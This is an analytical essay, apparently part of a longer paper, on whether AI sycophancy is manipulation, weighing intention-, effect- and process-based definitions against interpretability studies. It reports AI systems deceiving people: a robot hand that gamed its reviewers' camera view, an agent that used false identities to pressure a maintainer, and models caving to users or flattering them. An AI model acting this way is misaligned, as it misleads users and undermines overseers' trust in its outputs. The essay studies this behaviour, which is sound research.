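A sycophantic model can pass that test too easily. If a user writes "I believe the answer is B" and the model answers B, it has responded to the user's belief. But it may have used the sentence only as a cue, as a student might use a pencil mark next to option B in a second-hand textbook, or it may have treated the user's word as evidence about the question.

A manipulator treats the other person as a target whose beliefs or feelings will change depending on what the manipulator says. To manipulate a user, a model must therefore represent how the user would react to a given reply, as well as what the user thinks now. A model can use the user's opinion as a cue or as testimony without representing the user's reaction.

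The distinction suggests an argument that caving differs in kind from manipulation, because in caving the user influences the model rather than the reverse. If a witness changes his story under cross-examination, the barrister has influenced him, and nobody would say he manipulated the barrister.

The obvious reply is that agreement moves the user too, by making him surer. Suppose he is 70% confident that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991. He thinks the model would agree with him 95% of the time if he were right and 20% of the time if he were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the model's agreement should raise his confidence to

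(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92.

If the model actually agrees with anyone who insists, its agreement is worthless as evidence and he should have stayed at 70%.

Agreement can also win trust. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, lists conforming to someone's opinions as a common form of ingratiation, alongside flattery. A swindler who agrees with everything his victim says is manipulating the victim, even though the victim determines which opinions the swindler states.

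The reply is correct that influence runs both ways in most conversations, so its direction can't separate caving from manipulation. But the argument can be restated in terms of explanation instead of causes. Nobody could explain why the swindler agrees without mentioning what his agreement will do to the victim. If what the user said is enough to explain why a model caves, the model isn't treating the user as a target. Experiments can test whether it is enough.

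### Caving as updating on the user's word

A rational agent often should change its answer when someone disagrees, because other people's opinions are evidence. Atwell and colleagues try to separate this from sycophancy. They ask a model how likely an outcome X is, and how likely some piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. From these answers they compute the probability that the model ought to give X after learning E:

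P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | ¬X) · (1 − P(X))]

Atwell and colleagues then ask for that probability directly, using three versions of the prompt. One contains no opinion, one adds that an unnamed third party expects X, and one has the user say they expect X. They measure sycophancy as the extra shift in the probability when the opinion is the user's own. The "beliefs" here are only the probabilities the model states, and they make no claim about its internal states. They report sycophantic shifts in several models, on tasks such as judging whether an action is moral.

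In the Berlin Wall case, updating on the user's objection can't justify the reply. If the model gives 1989 a probability of 0.98 and 1991 the remaining 0.02, the two dates become equally probable only if the user is 49 times as likely to object when he is right as when he is wrong. But a model might still be updating on the objection and giving it far too much weight.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this is what happens when models give in to users on factual questions. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models (Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6) answered correctly, and added a claim that one of the wrong options was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often when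 it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often.

Their most relevant experiment for the target-model condition varied who would see the answer. In some prompts, they told the model that the user would see it and might respond, and in others that only an independent grader would see it. A model that agrees in order to please the user, or to change what he thinks, should agree less when he won't see the answer. The user's mistake shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. The researchers also checked that the models understood who the audience was and could act on that information when it mattered.

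The models kept agreeing even when agreement could not affect the user, so explaining that agreement doesn't require a model of the target's beliefs. However, the models were told in every prompt that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed a reason to please the user that exists in ordinary conversation. A model that learned to placate users in training might also keep doing it out of habit when nobody is watching.

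The same researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible for sycophancy in two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 weights (the numbers adjusted during training), about one in ten million, and changed them to zero. The models gave in less often and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from credible sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, roughly a third of the chosen weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they used fresh examples of sycophancy. Sycophancy and accepting credible corrections therefore seem to depend partly on the same weights.

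Less sycophantic models may just be less likely to accept anyone's answer. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also accepted a credible source's answer much less often (27% compared with 98%). The account covers only cases where a model gives in to the user, since Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that excessive praise or emotional validation uses the same mechanism.

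### What researchers have found inside the models

A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can look for patterns in these activations that accompany a behaviour, and alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changes.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, came closest to asking how a model represents its user. They gave seven open models of similar size multiple-choice questions, along with a sentence in which the user endorsed a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference, changing the rate by at most 4.4% in any model. Grammatical person mattered more, with "I believe" producing 13.6% more sycophancy on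 average than "they believe".

To find where the user's opinion takes over, the researchers checked which answer the model would favour if it stopped at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's answer became dominant at around layer 19. Copying activations from layer 32 of a run without the opinion into a run with it cut sycophancy by 36%. This is limited evidence about the mechanism because layer 32 is the model's last, and swapping activations there is close to swapping the answers themselves.

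Wang and colleagues found that the activations for beginners, intermediates and experts overlap, but this isn't enough to show that the models don't represent the user's expertise at all, as they conclude. The overlap is in a summary of the activations, so it shows only that the information isn't prominent in that summary. Prompts with no claim of expertise did produce distinct activations, but they also lacked the introductory sentence that the others had. The models' behaviour does suggest that they weren't weighing the user's credibility as a careful listener would. The frontier models in the updating experiments did respond to how reliable a source seemed, though those sources were external and Wang's users were describing themselves.

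To test whether sycophantic behaviours share a mechanism, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's activations over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that didn't. The difference is a direction in activation space, and adding some of it while the model runs should increase the behaviour.

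In Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity about 0.99) and almost unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07). The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both. Adding the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged across layers, and the other behaviours by about 1 point at most. The behaviours separated less cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

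A model that gives in to a user can be in a different internal state from one that sincerely agrees, even when the words are the same. This is relevant to the insincerity condition for deception. But the false-agreement examples all contain false claims and the true-agreement examples all contain true ones, so the difference may partly reflect whether the model represents the claim as false. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how their results relate to honesty and deception. They used only linear methods. They also wrote the praise in the training examples themselves, so the praise results may not hold for flattery that models produce unprompted.

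Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, make a claim that sounds closer to one about motive. They distinguish warm accommodation, strategic ingratiation and fearful avoidance of conflict, and instructed Gemma-2-9B-it to adopt a persona of each kind in 948 social situations. They also included a neutral and an anti-sycophantic condition. Another language model, shown only the responses, identified which of the five conditions produced them 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple linear classifier trained on the activations separated the personas perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

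Each persona came with its own instructions, so a classifier could succeed by detecting traces of them. To rule this out, the researchers wrote 80 scenarios without personas and still got 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 for the three modes. However, each mode had its own kind of trigger. The ingratiation scenarios offered status or promotion and the conflict-avoidance ones featured hostile people, so a classifier could do just as well by telling a promotion from a threat. Classifiers trained on the persona prompts performed near chance (33%) on the new scenarios at most layers. After the researchers rescaled the activations to remove the general effect of having a persona, accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text of the situations. The label "strategic ingratiation" describes the prompt and is not evidence that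 the model was being strategic.

None of these experiments tested whether a model represents what its user will believe after reading the reply. Such a test would have to find a pattern that tracks the user's belief separately from what the model treats as true and from the words the user typed. It would also have to show that altering this pattern changes what the model says to the user. Without that evidence, it could not rule out that the model represents the user's beliefs but never uses them to influence anyone.

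### How the four cases come out

Planned flattery almost by definition involves a model of the target's beliefs. For example, an assistant might praise a manager because it expects praise to make her trust it, and hide its purpose because she might refuse to cooperate if she knew. Even if it follows a general method that works on most managers, it still represents her as someone whose trust it can raise with words.

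Tailored praise also qualifies, and more clearly than it did under intention-based definitions, because the assistant identifies which users reward flattery and uses what they want to choose its words. This is true even if it follows a fixed rule and would go on flattering someone whose rating was guaranteed. Researchers have also studied models trained to single out susceptible users. A stricter definition that requires the assistant to represent beliefs as well as wants might exclude tailored praise, because the assistant may register only that a user responds well to compliments, without representing what she thinks of her draft.

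An assistant that praises everyone alike uses no information about any particular user. If a definition of manipulation requires a model of the individual, uniform praise does not meet it, however effusive, and differs in kind from planned flattery. A looser definition could accept a general model of people, but the assistant would still have to use that model. An assistant that praises every draft because it represents people as liking praise would meet this requirement, while one that praises only out of habit would not. Convincing evidence that users had come to dislike compliments should change the first assistant's behavior but not the second's.

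Caving usually falls outside the definition too. The updating experiments suggest that much of it requires only that the model give too much weight to the user's claim, at least on multiple-choice questions of fact. Atwell's and Wang's results both show a stronger effect when the opinion is the user's own, and nobody has established why. If a model gave up its answer of 1989 because it represented this user as someone who would be annoyed by a correction and placated by agreement, it would be doing what the tailoring assistant does, but with agreement instead of praise.

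## Definitions by the effect on the target

Under outcome-based definitions, influence is manipulation if it leaves a person with a false belief, changes what they want, makes them worse off or impairs their ability to choose. Researchers can apply these definitions without showing that a chatbot represents what its user will believe after reading a reply. Nobody has shown that yet, and it may be years before anyone can.

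People object to manipulation largely because of what it does to its victims. Suppose a chatbot tells a pensioner for weeks that she has a gift for investing, and she then moves her savings into a worthless fund. She loses the same amount whether the chatbot was trying to get her money or had only picked up a habit of complimenting users. A regulator that had to prove an aim before stepping in couldn't help her in the second case. Her losses are also much easier to verify than the chatbot's aim.

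Definitions based on effects also don't require a theory of machine minds. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp a ball, using human approval as the reward. The reviewers watched from one camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to have grasped the ball. The system had no explicit awareness of the reviewers. A definition that requires the system to have a model of its target would exclude this case, even though the reviewers came to believe something false and their approval reinforced the behavior.

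### Which effects count

Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of "some outcome other than the truth". The system needn't aim to produce false beliefs or have beliefs of its own. Sycophancy qualifies because a model that has learned to please users will regularly mislead them. Park and colleagues concede that sycophancy is "more complex" than strategic deception, since the model may not "know" that it is misleading anyone, but they include it because it poses related risks and calls for similar remedies.

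This definition covers more than effects, because its clause about another outcome concerns what the system is optimising for. To apply that clause, an investigator usually has to look at how the developers trained the system. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), narrows the definition further by requiring that the false beliefs secure "self-beneficial outcomes". It is unclear how a chatbot would benefit from a user's false belief about a date. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) is closer to a pure effect test. It counts any outputs that "reliably mislead other parties", and the causes it lists include biased feedback from human raters and a system's inaccurate model of the world.

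Other definitions concern the target's preferences. Carroll and colleagues report that one paper on recommender systems equates manipulation with "any significant change in preference". By that definition, a music app would be manipulating a listener who discovers through it that she likes opera.

A definition that required harm would exclude the opera lover. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from the account of harm they describe as the most widely accepted, that an action harms someone if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it.

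People can also lose some of their ability to choose without being worse off in any other way. Changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. Carroll and colleagues note that one could call even this harmful, because it supersedes people's autonomy. Park and colleagues warn of "enfeeblement", in which sycophantic systems lull users into handing over more and more decisions. A writer whose assistant approves of everything may stop looking for faults herself. A researcher could test for this by asking her to find the faults in a draft without the assistant.

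### How sycophancy becomes a subtype of deception

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, say they follow Park's definition, but they word it differently, defining deception as "outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients". They leave out the clause about another outcome, so the definition can be applied without establishing what the model was pursuing. They also add the word "maintain", which matters when a model caves to a user. If a user insists that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 and the model gives in, it helps to maintain a false belief that it didn't induce.

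Their main example is a chatbot that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The chatbot may lack accurate information and be producing a plausible sentence. It may have access to evidence against the claim but agree with her because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that her belief would serve, such as keeping her engaged. The chatbot says the same thing in all three cases, and all three count as deception.

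Shi and colleagues then arrange such cases by how goal-directed they are. They place most current sycophancy at the "behavioural" end, where misleading outputs are side effects of training. In the more goal-directed "strategic sycophancy", the model represents what the user believes, predicts that agreement will be advantageous, and agrees even though its internal representations indicate that the user is wrong.

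Under this definition, caving and planned flattery are therefore both deception and differ only in how goal-directed they are. But hallucination is deception too. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent has deceived the lawyer who cites it in court, though few people would say it manipulated him.

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, but they take deception to involve an intention to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Shi's definition of deception has no such requirement. One therefore cannot infer that sycophancy is manipulation because it is deception, since the inference uses "deception" in two senses. To conclude that sycophancy is manipulation, one would have to define manipulation by its effects as well, and then either accept that hallucination is manipulation or find a reason to exclude it.

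Ye and colleagues point out that Shi's classification depends on sycophancy's possible effects on users' beliefs, which most empirical studies of sycophancy don't directly measure. Some experiments find that sycophantic chatbots make people more confident and more extreme in their attitudes, but benchmarks that record only models' outputs don't measure these effects.

### Compared with what?

Something affects a person only if things would have gone differently for her without it, and nobody can observe how they would have gone. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20%. Since 80% survive under either treatment, survival rates alone don't reveal that 10% of the patients who get treatment B die of it when they would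 have recovered without it, while treatment A kills no one.

Their measure of harm compares the action *a* with a default action *ā*. If the context is *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

h = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over the outcomes y\* that the default might have produced, and U is how well off the person is. For each of these outcomes, one takes the amount by which she would have been better off and weights it by how likely that outcome was, given what actually happened.

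The result depends heavily on the default. Suppose a writer is 50% confident that her novel is ready for publishers. The novel isn't ready, but an assistant calls it excellent and her confidence rises to 70%.

| What would have happened otherwise | Her confidence in that case | Effect of the praise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes her mind | 50% | +20 points |
| She rereads the novel next morning | 40% | +30 points |
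| A doting friend praises it | 75% | −5 points |
| An honest assistant reviews it | 20% | +50 points |

In every row she ends up at 70%, and the same praise has made her either much more overconfident or slightly less.

The doting friend raises a problem that philosophers call preemption. Richens and colleagues describe Alice, who robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, but Alice still harmed him. To account for this, they measure only the direct effect of Alice's action on Bob, leaving out the fact that it also stopped Eve. An investigator could likewise leave out the friend. But Richens and colleagues don't always exclude indirect effects, so someone has to judge which ones to count.

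Another of their examples is closer to sycophancy. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, only failed to benefit him. But if she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for the clubs, she has harmed him. The default depends on what she owes him. Similarly, an assistant that lets a user's mistake stand has harmed the user if it owes them an honest assessment, but has only been unhelpful if it owes them nothing.

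Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they consider the freedom to choose it an advantage. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives a rival formal definition that also needs a baseline, because it includes a default level of utility.

### Natural shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to construct a baseline for recommender systems. They define "safe shifts" as preference changes they trust not to be particularly problematic, and flag any recommender that takes users far from them. The simplest option is to count only the user's initial preferences as safe, which they call "very crude" because people change anyway. They also propose using "natural" shifts, which they approximate as how preferences would develop if users received random recommendations.

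To measure the distance from a safe shift, they take each item a user chooses and compare its value to her under two sets of preferences:

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item she chooses at step t, u_t represents her preferences under the recommender, and u_t^safe represents the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. If she now values a conspiracy video at 0.9 and would naturally have valued it at 0.4, that video adds 0.5 to the distance.

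In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, which used only simulated users, a recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences to a single point. Natural preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. This recommender scored 35% worse on the metric than one that considered only immediate engagement. The immediate-engagement recommender scored 40% worse than one with a built-in penalty for manipulating preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will also penalise some safe recommenders.

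Carroll and colleagues point out in their later paper that calling these shifts "natural" conceals value judgements. If users would become more politically polarised without the system, one that kept them moderate would look manipulative. It is unclear whether the absence of a recommender means a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all. Designers must also decide which parts of a person, such as beliefs or moods, a system shouldn't have an incentive to change.

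A natural shift is even harder to define for chatbots, since a chatbot that gave random answers would be no use as a comparison. The obvious baseline is the honest assistant in the table, and flattery compares badly with it, as it should. But this baseline already contains a standard for how assistants ought to talk to people, so the judgment against flattery depends in large part on that standard, when it was supposed to depend on the effect.

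### Twenty points by argument or by flattery

Two very different kinds of influence can have the same effect, even when people agree on the baseline. Suppose two women are each 50% confident that the café they want to open will break even. An assistant shows one of them that she has counted the rent twice, and her confidence rises to 70%. A second assistant tells the other woman that she has a rare instinct for business, and her confidence also rises to 70%. Both open their cafés and break even. Their beliefs moved 20 points towards the truth and they earned the same amount, but only the flattery looks manipulative.

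Someone who defines manipulation by its effects can reply that we should measure those effects across many users. Suppose half of all such cafés break even and every owner starts out 50% confident that theirs will. Flattery raises everyone's confidence to 70%. Good arguments raise it to 70% for owners of viable cafés and lower it to 30% for the others. The average squared gap between confidence and outcome (the Brier score, where lower is better) is 0.25 at the start, 0.29 after flattery and 0.09 after good arguments. This is a good reason to define deception by systematic effects, as Park and Shi both do.

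The reply works for an assistant that flatters everyone, but not for one that knows which cafés are viable, flatters their owners and plays on everyone else's fears. That assistant also scores 0.09. It has improved people's beliefs without giving them reasons, yet under an outcome-based definition that uses only accuracy, it is no different from the assistant that argues well.

### When the target refuses

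In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, an AI agent used false identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project, who refused. Under a definition that requires changed conduct or resulting harm, this would not be manipulation. Yet most people would call the agent's behaviour manipulative without needing to know how the maintainer responded.

One could call behavior "attempted manipulation" when it fails to affect its target, just as a failed murder is attempted murder. But an attempt requires intent, which outcome-based definitions were meant to avoid.

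The better option is to count likely effects as well as actual ones. Park and colleagues refer to patterns of behaviour that "tend towards" false beliefs, and Richens and colleagues calculate the expected harm of an action before anyone knows the outcome. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, use a similar test for one form of sycophancy, excessive validation and praise, which "must be capable of misguiding the user". Even a reply that the user ignores can meet this condition.

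This concession removes much of the appeal of defining manipulation by its effects, because nobody can observe a likely effect in a single case. An investigator has to choose a group of people to estimate it from. Perhaps 5 in 100 maintainers would give in to such pressure, but this one might never have done so. If there are few past cases, the investigator will have to infer the likely effect from something else, such as the method or the agent's aim. She might reason that false identities tend to mislead people, or that the agent would have kept trying until it succeeded.

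The problem is less serious for common behaviour. Researchers can show inflated praise to thousands of volunteers and measure how many believe it, but they have few elaborate plots to study. The likely effects of sycophancy are therefore easier to estimate than those of the behaviour people most readily call manipulation.

### The four cases

*Caving* counts as manipulation if maintaining a false belief is enough, and the case is stronger if the user becomes more confident in the wrong date. Whether it also counts as harm depends on what he does with the date, and on whether the outcome is compared with that of a model that kept to 1989 or with no conversation at all.

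Under these definitions, whether uniform praise is manipulative depends on the reader. A novice may believe it, while an editor who knows that the assistant praises everything will discount it. If every user learned to discount the praise, the assistant would no longer be manipulative, even though its responses had not changed.

*Tailored praise* reaches fewer people, because the assistant gives everyone else a plain assessment, but it may have a stronger effect on those it reaches. However, a definition based on false beliefs would leave out any user who enjoys the flattery without believing it.

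If the test is false belief, *planned flattery* counts as manipulation as soon as the manager trusts the assistant for the wrong reasons. If the test is changed conduct, it counts once she grants access to the files. If the test is harm, it may never count, since the assistant might only want to organize the files.

Sycophancy and manipulation are easiest to place on one scale under definitions based on the effect on the target. False belief, changed preferences, harm and impaired choice all come in degrees, and any of the four assistants could cause them. Under these definitions, no fact about an assistant's internals can rule out manipulation, so sycophancy can't differ from it in kind.

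Sycophancy can outrank plotting on this scale because it is more common. Suppose that in 2% of a million conversations, sycophancy leaves the user with a false belief that costs them £10, and that one user falls for a plot that costs her £50,000. The sycophancy has cost £200,000 in total, four times as much as the plot, though the plot was far worse for its victim. If the plot had cost £5 million, the order would be reversed. Shi and colleagues similarly describe behavioural deception as causing harm now, and strategic deception as less certain but potentially more severe, and possibly harder to correct if a model resisted. An overseer who ranks risks by observed harm will therefore probably put ordinary sycophancy first until a costly plot has succeeded.

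## Definitions by how the influence works

An assistant that flatters the owners of viable cafés and frightens everyone else can leave its users with beliefs as accurate as those produced by good arguments. Process-based definitions can still distinguish the two methods because they depend on how the beliefs were formed. If an assistant tells an owner that she has counted the rent twice, she can check the figure, and the argument fails if she made no mistake. A compliment about her rare instinct for business gives her nothing to check and would raise her confidence just as much if her café were bound to fail.

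On this view, manipulation is objectionable because of what it does to a person's reasoning, even if it does them no further harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Irving helped Tonya, and perhaps he was right to do what he did, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. A definition based on harm can't explain why. It is also hard to apply to the AI agent that used false identities on a software maintainer who refused to give in, whereas under many process-based definitions, using false identities is enough to count as manipulation.

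In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish "process harm", the damage to a person's reasoning, from any "outcome harm" that follows. They focus on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much between people. A chatbot that persuades users to count calories may help one reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight.

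Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum similarly argue, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, that online manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss disagrees. She points out that manipulated people usually still make their own choices, and concludes that their autonomy is intact. But a writer who wrongly thinks her novel is finished has lost something even if she alone decides where to send it, because her choice is now less likely to get her what she wants.

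### Bypassing, hiding and tricking

The simplest way to define manipulation as damage to reasoning is to say that it bypasses reasoning altogether. A subliminal message that made viewers reach for a Coke without thinking would fit this definition, and it would clearly be manipulation. But none of the ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya works this way. For example, she can't feel guilty without thinking about what she owes him. Flattery doesn't bypass reasoning either, since a writer who submits her novel because an assistant called it excellent may have reasoned well from a bad premise.

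A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation, is too broad. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may tell a smoker nothing new and work mainly through fear or disgust, yet few people consider these warnings manipulative. One could reply that fear is a reasonable response to cancer, so the pictures do appeal to reason. But then the definition has to specify which emotional appeals are reasonable, and that is more or less the question it was supposed to answer.

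Another option is to define manipulation as hidden influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do. They require that the target is unaware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, explains why this is tempting. If someone notices an influence and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong, and if they go along unwillingly, it starts to look like coercion. Secrecy seems to distinguish manipulation from both cases.

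However, manipulation can be done openly, as when someone sulks. Klenk's example is a guilt trip, and a teenager who nags his parents for a phone hides neither his method nor his aim. Secrecy alone also doesn't make an act manipulative, since a patient may never notice what a nurse does during an operation.

Robert Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery broader than lying. He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and a manipulator tries to make them fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something less relevant. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago gives Othello both false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Anne Barnhill adds that falling short in these ways is typically not in the target's interest.

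This handles the smoking pictures well, because fear is a fitting response to the danger. It also covers flattery that contains no false statement. For example, an assistant that praises a novel's dialogue without mentioning that the plot makes no sense keeps the author's attention on the wrong thing.

Nagging is again the main counterexample. A parent who buys the phone to get some peace need not believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. In 2025, Noggle proposed that people who give in to such pressure also make a mistake, because they act against their own better judgement. But the parent might think that buying the phone is best, even for only an hour's quiet.

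### What takes the place of intention

Most of these definitions also require an intention, so they are not yet behavioural. Noggle speaks of an "attempt" to make someone's mental states fall short, and his version depends on whether the influencer regards those states as faulty. An investigator would therefore have to find out what a chatbot thinks of the novel it is praising. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which the praise induces a faulty belief if the novel is in fact bad.

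Without a requirement of intention, an objective standard would also count honest mistakes, so a behavioural definition needs something else to exclude accidents.

Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, use benefit to the system. They call a language agent's communication manipulative if

1. a person registers something from the agent,
2. the person responds in a way that benefits the agent, and
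3. the response results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state, or pressure (a cost that the agent imposes for not doing what it says).

They suggest assessing benefit by the agent's objective function, such as the reward it receives in training. Errors that mislead someone but earn no reward don't count as manipulation. Suppose a writer reads an assistant's false praise during training, believes it and gives the response a high rating. She has registered the praise, and her rating benefits the assistant and results from a false belief. Under this definition, the assistant has manipulated her, whether or not it intended to.

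It is less clear whether the praise manipulates her if she enjoys it without believing it. Kenton and colleagues' first example of manipulation is charming someone with compliments. But they note that charm doesn't fit the trickery account, and a compliment imposes no penalty. So charm that misleads nobody can qualify only by bypassing deliberation, and they say it isn't clear what counts as bypassing it.

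Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad, since it could include a joke that briefly misleads the listener, a plot twist, or the smoking pictures. They accept this because they would rather know about all such influence, including the harmless kind. The definition is also narrow in one respect, because it requires the person to respond as the agent's objective favours. The maintainer who refused therefore does not count as manipulated. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) points out that definitions listing alternatives don't explain what trickery and pressure have in common, or why both deserve the same moral response.

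El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs as those likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The definition depends on an output's likely effects rather than on intention. An output that influences no one can therefore still count as manipulative if it was likely to have those effects.

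### Where researchers have placed sycophancy

El-Sayed and colleagues also sort the features that make AI systems persuasive into six mechanisms. One is called "manipulative strategies" and includes gaslighting, threats and fearmongering. Flattery and sycophancy appear under a different mechanism, "trust and rapport", with politeness and mirroring. The researchers rate this mechanism's risk of harm as intermediate because, they argue, trust makes people more receptive to good arguments as well as to manipulation.

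This suggests that sycophancy makes manipulation easier without being manipulation itself. But the taxonomy doesn't fit the definition very well. Calling a bad draft excellent appears to meet every part of the definition, because it misrepresents information and is likely to change what the writer believes and make her next decision worse.

Behaviour close to sycophancy also turns up under "personalisation", the mechanism with the lowest rating. The example is an assistant that learns that a user doubts human-caused climate change and then shows him less that contradicts him. El-Sayed and colleagues say that their ranking is not an exact science, and they offer it only as a guide to which mechanisms to tackle first. (Google DeepMind researchers later built the experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* on this work.)

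*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) classifies sycophancy as manipulative outright. The benchmark covers six "dark patterns", designs that steer users against their own intentions, often for profit. A response counts as sycophantic if it contains "even slight dishonesty" that reinforces the user's echo chamber. Across 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, sycophancy was the rarest of the six patterns, appearing in 13% of conversations (from 1% to 32% depending on the model). "Sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it, appeared in 79%.

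The 13% figure is weak evidence about flattery, because the sycophancy prompts mostly test whether the model agrees with a conspiracy theory or pseudoscience, such as a flat Earth. Ingratiating behaviour falls partly under another pattern, "user retention", which appeared in 77% of conversations, but those prompts came from users who asked for friendship or emotional support. The judges were language models, and their agreement with human annotators on sycophancy ranged from 0.27 to 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

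Sycophancy's inclusion on the list is also weak evidence that it is manipulation. Another of the six patterns, "harmful generation", includes behaviour that doesn't manipulate the user, such as writing a persuasive essay in favour of starvation diets because the user asked for one.

### Klenk's account: indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defines manipulation in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) as influence that pursues a goal by a method that was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. A manipulator picks whatever method works, while someone who persuades honestly picks a method because it will show the other person a reason to act, believe or feel something.

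This single condition covers both trickery and pressure. Iago drops a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello, and the teenager nags because nagging gets results. Neither chose his method for what it would reveal to the other person. The condition also covers systems that nobody built to deceive. Klenk describes YouTube's "watch next" algorithm as optimising for a goal without regard to whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch it.

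An assistant that learned to praise every draft because praise earned high ratings fits this description closely. It praises a weak draft because praise scored well in training, regardless of what the praise would show the writer about her draft. The description doesn't require a plan, a model of the writer or secrecy, so applying it doesn't depend on most of the facts about a chatbot's internals that researchers have struggled to establish.

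"Not caring" does sound like a state of mind, though. People can blame a salesman for not caring whether his customers need what he sells because he could have cared, while a stone is indifferent to everything and manipulates nobody. Klenk's definition avoids this problem because it concerns what explains the method, and something can be missing from an explanation without anyone having an attitude towards it. (He used to call manipulation "careless" but found that the word suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care.)

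Requiring a goal might bring intention back into the definition, so Klenk requires a function instead. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, and he argues that a design can have such a function even if nobody intended it. Similarly, an orchid's flower has the function of attracting wasps, although the orchid intends nothing. If training kept an assistant's praise because of the ratings it earned, earning ratings is the function of the praise, even if the finished assistant would keep giving praise no matter what the user did. This account doesn't require intention, but an investigator may have to look at how the developers trained the system, so it overlaps with incentive-based definitions and isn't purely behavioural.

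A bigger problem is that the account may be too broad. Klenk borrows an example from Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they will win. Klenk considers her manipulative, since she would switch to lies if they worked better. By the same reasoning, an assistant that gives the right date for the fall of the Berlin Wall because raters reward right answers would be manipulating the user. The tailoring assistant would be manipulating even the users who get its plain assessment. Klenk says it remains a key challenge to avoid classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

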